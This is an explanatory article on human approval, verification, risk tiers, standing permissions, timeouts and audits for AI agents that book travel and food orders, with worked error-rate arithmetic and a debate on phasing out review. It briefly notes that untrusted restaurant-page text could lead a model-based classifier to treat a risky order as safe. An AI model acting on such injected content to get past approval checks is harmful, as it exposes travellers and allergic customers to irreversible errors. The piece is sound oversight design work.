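A single trip may need 12 forms for flights, hotels, a rental car, insurance and airport transfers. If each has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%

A company that counts errors per form will report a 1% error rate, even though about one traveller in nine has something wrong in the 12 forms for their trip. A verifier that catches 90% of the errors on each form lowers the share of affected travellers to 1.2%. A person who approves all 12 forms before submission and catches 70% of errors lowers it to 3.5%.

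Real errors often aren't independent. If the agent misreads "next Friday", it may put the wrong date on the flight, the hotel and the car. If the average error rate stays at 1% per form, this clustering means that fewer trips go wrong, but each bad trip has more errors to fix. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, also warns that an agent's small mistake can cascade through a workflow.

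If the traveller will approve only once, the best time is after the agent has filled in everything it can without paying and before the first non-refundable purchase. The traveller can then see the whole itinerary together and notice, for example, that the hotel booking starts a day after the flight lands. Approval at the end is too late if the agent paid for the flight on the third form. Approval after the fourth form leaves the remaining eight unseen, with a 7.7% chance of an error among them.

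Some sites won't hold a booking without payment, so the agent can't always prepare all 12 forms first. The traveller can instead approve the dates, names, cities and budget, since later forms copy them. Software can then compare each later form with what the traveller approved. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking an agent's authority at every sensitive action, especially after a delay or a retry. For example, the agent should stop if the hotel's price rises above the approved budget.

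### Scattered misses and missing rules

Reviewers who work separately tend to make mistakes on different orders. One may overlook satay at the end of a shift, and another may catch the same dish the next morning. But they can make mistakes on the same orders if the whole team is tired during a holiday rush. A shared guide that treats a blank allergen field as "no peanuts" would also lead every reviewer who follows it to approve the satay.

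Software with a missing rule makes the same mistake every time. Suppose 1,000 orders a month conflict with a customer's allergy, 20 of them because of sesame, and a developer has left sesame off the allergen list. The software stops the other 980 and passes all 20. Its catch rate is 98%, yet customers with a sesame allergy have no protection. Reviewers who catch 70% of conflicts would do worse overall, but they would stop about 14 of the 20 sesame orders. Any of those 14 could prompt someone to ask why the software had passed it.

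A missing rule is easier to fix than a team's fatigue. Adding the rule protects every later order, and a company with good records can find the customers who received earlier orders. But someone has to notice that the rule is missing. The company can look for such gaps by running a test order for every allergen it knows about, including some that its menus rarely mention.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to test for failures that nobody has thought of. Testers calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case will fail in a way the tests haven't yet shown, and they keep testing until that limit falls below a chosen value. The simplest version assumes that they draw cases at random from the same population as real use. If one order in 5,000 involves a sesame allergy, 300 random test orders will probably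 include none, so testers would need thousands of orders or would have to seek out such customers.

Planted errors can test reviewers as well as software. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known bad items among the requests that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. Comparing that count with what people catch when they have plenty of time shows how much the workload matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends removing output targets that discourage careful review. For instance, a travel company that pays reviewers by the number of approvals gives them a reason not to check for wrong dates. Planted orders must never reach a restaurant or an airline.

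### Risk tiers, standing permissions and timeouts

A risk tier is a class of actions that get the same level of checking because their possible harm and reversibility are similar. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent takes them on its own. "Notify" actions carry medium risk, and the agent goes ahead but tells the people responsible. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person to approve them. An automated check first removes requests that break a rule, so reviewers are left with the ambiguous ones.

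Food and travel orders could fit those tiers like this:

| Order | Tier | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza that might have the wrong topping | Autonomous | The verifier checks the order and the agent places it |
| Refundable flight | Notify | The agent books it and immediately tells the traveller the date, fare and deadline for cancelling |
| Non-refundable flight | Approve | The traveller confirms the city, date and fare terms before payment |
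| Dinner for someone with a peanut allergy | Approve | A fixed rule blocks known conflicts, and the user approves what remains |

A pizza order doesn't fit the first tier perfectly, because the restaurant can't take back a cooked pizza, but it belongs there because a mistake costs so little. A second page of guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, puts all financial transactions among the actions that need stricter approval, which would include pizza orders.

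A standing permission can solve that problem. The user approves a specific kind of order once, and the agent can repeat it without asking. AWS advises companies to limit each permission to a specific action, let people revoke it, and keep a record that others can inspect. "A margherita from this restaurant, up to $20, delivered to my home" is narrow enough. "Order any dinner" is what AWS calls a wildcard, which it advises against granting. Riskier actions should be ineligible or need a fresh confirmation at set intervals. A user with a peanut allergy might pre-approve one dish from one restaurant, but should have to confirm it again every few months and whenever the recipe changes.

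The software that assigns the tier should follow fixed rules. AWS warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could lead it to classify a risky action as safe. The claim "suitable for all allergies" on a restaurant page shouldn't be able to move an order into the autonomous tier. An allergy in the user's profile should put the order in the top tier regardless of what is on the page.

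Approval requests also need a time limit. When nobody answers, AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or using a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. The agent could drop a dinner order after ten minutes and tell the user while restaurants are still open. Blocking a flight booking is less clearly safe, since the traveller could lose the last seat home. The agent could instead try a second contact or ask the airline to hold the seat.

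AWS sells the products it recommends for each of these steps, but the tiers don't depend on its software, and Reid and colleagues recommend a similar division.

### Auditing orders that nobody approved

An audit checks a random sample of the orders that went through without human approval. Auditing 300 bookings a month at 45 seconds each would take the travel company less than four hours. A fault that affects 1% of bookings has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 3% chance, so a random audit will rarely find the missing sesame rule. A food service should audit orders from customers with allergies separately and at a much higher rate. The auditors also need their own source of allergen information, or they will repeat the software's mistake.

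Trusted Health's *Auto-curation* describes this kind of arrangement at a company that matches clinicians with jobs. Its agents turn rough job listings into completed forms covering the hospital unit, pay, hours and required certificates. The company says 92% of incoming jobs now go live without human review, for about 13 cents each. Auditors check the work afterward. They approved between 85% and 96% of the jobs over several weeks, and about 96% in the latest week.

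The agents fill in the same form as the company's human staff, and the same software checks it. When a combination of fields is invalid, the agent sees the same error message a person would and can try again. If an auditor finds a mistake, the company turns that job into a permanent test. In one case, an agent assigned a job to the wrong type of hospital unit because it gave too much weight to heart monitoring and too little to the number of patients per nurse. Engineers changed the instructions, reran all the tests and released the fix the same day.

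These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in making its technology look successful. Even if they are accurate, they don't support removing approval from flight bookings. Trusted Health can correct a job listing after publishing it, and it says some of the rejected jobs had only minor faults. If auditors objected to 4% to 15% of 20,000 non-refundable bookings a month, 800 to 3,000 travellers could have a problem that nobody could cheaply undo.

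### How many correct orders it takes to drop approval

A company that wants to drop approval first needs evidence that errors are rare. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. So 3,000 orders without an error support a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 error-free orders. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned test of how reliably AI agents operate networks, uses the same rule and concludes that a few hundred runs without damage are needed to claim a damage rate below 1%.

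A large company can collect this evidence far faster than a single user. The travel company makes 3,000 bookings in under five days. It would need 15 months to make 300,000, and checking them all would take 3,750 hours. The agent's model would probably change during that time, which would weaken the evidence from earlier bookings.

The rule also assumes that checkers find every error. If they find only 70%, the company needs about 4,300 bookings with no errors found to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If checkers who catch every error find one, the company needs about 4,700 bookings in total to support the same claim. The orders must also be varied, because 3,000 margherita pizzas from one restaurant provide little evidence about satay orders, and dinners for people without allergies provide no evidence that the allergy check works.

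The sample should match the orders that will go out without approval. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how to use expert-checked answers from a pilot to choose a rule for releasing AI answers without review. The company sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers and the highest acceptable chance of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate. The experts must check the answers that each rule would release. A travel company that plans to send flagged bookings to staff should measure errors among the unflagged ones, before anyone has corrected them.

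An error rate below 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for pizza toppings, but it leaves a serious risk for someone with a severe allergy. Most services would need a very long time to collect 300,000 independent orders from customers with allergies, so much of the evidence would have to come from deliberate tests. Until that evidence exists, it is safer to keep human approval for those orders.

### Whether human review should be temporary

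Amir Balaish, chief executive of Wenrix, argues in the travel-industry publication PhocusWire that human review of complex travel changes should be a transition to full automation. Wenrix sells software that handles ticket exchanges and refunds, so it gains when travel companies automate this work.

His best argument concerns major disruptions. If a storm leaves 5,000 passengers needing new flights, an agent may find each one a seat in seconds, but approving the bookings at 45 seconds each would take one reviewer 62.5 hours. Ten reviewers would need more than six hours, and many of the seats would be gone by then. Delay can do more harm than the occasional wrong booking, especially if the passenger can still change it.

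Balaish says that one large online travel agency lets the software complete more than 93% of its servicing cases without review, at 99.8% accuracy. He doesn't explain who measured the accuracy or how. At those rates, if the agency handled 20,000 cases a month, the software would complete 18,600 without review and get about 37 of them wrong. If each error cost $20, the total loss would be about $740 a month, far less than the roughly $5,800 it would cost to review every automated case at $25 an hour. If each error cost $400, the loss would be nearly $15,000. Reviewers would then be worth paying for if they caught 70% of the errors, which would save about $10,400, but not if they caught only 20%.

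Wenrix also promises to pay the bills travel agencies receive for its software's mistakes. This promise is a reasonable substitute for review when money can fix the mistake, but it provides no comparable remedy for a missed funeral or an allergic reaction. Balaish himself would keep people involved when a traveller's intentions are unclear or when human judgment or empathy improves the result.

Those who favour keeping human review can have commercial interests too. Balaish points out that travel management companies, which arrange business trips, justify their fees partly by offering personal service. AWS sells tools for running approvals. Reid and colleagues have less obvious reason to favour either side, since a government department funded their report. They would keep human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm. They would also leave some decisions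 entirely to people, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. A company that automated every rebooking for two years might have nobody on its staff who could take over when the software failed.

A travel company could accept Balaish's argument for refunds and for rebookings that travellers can still change. For non-refundable tickets, it should keep human approval until audits of its own bookings show that the remaining errors cost less than the reviews. Wenrix's 99.8% comes from another company's mix of cases, so the error rate for a different set of bookings could be several times higher.
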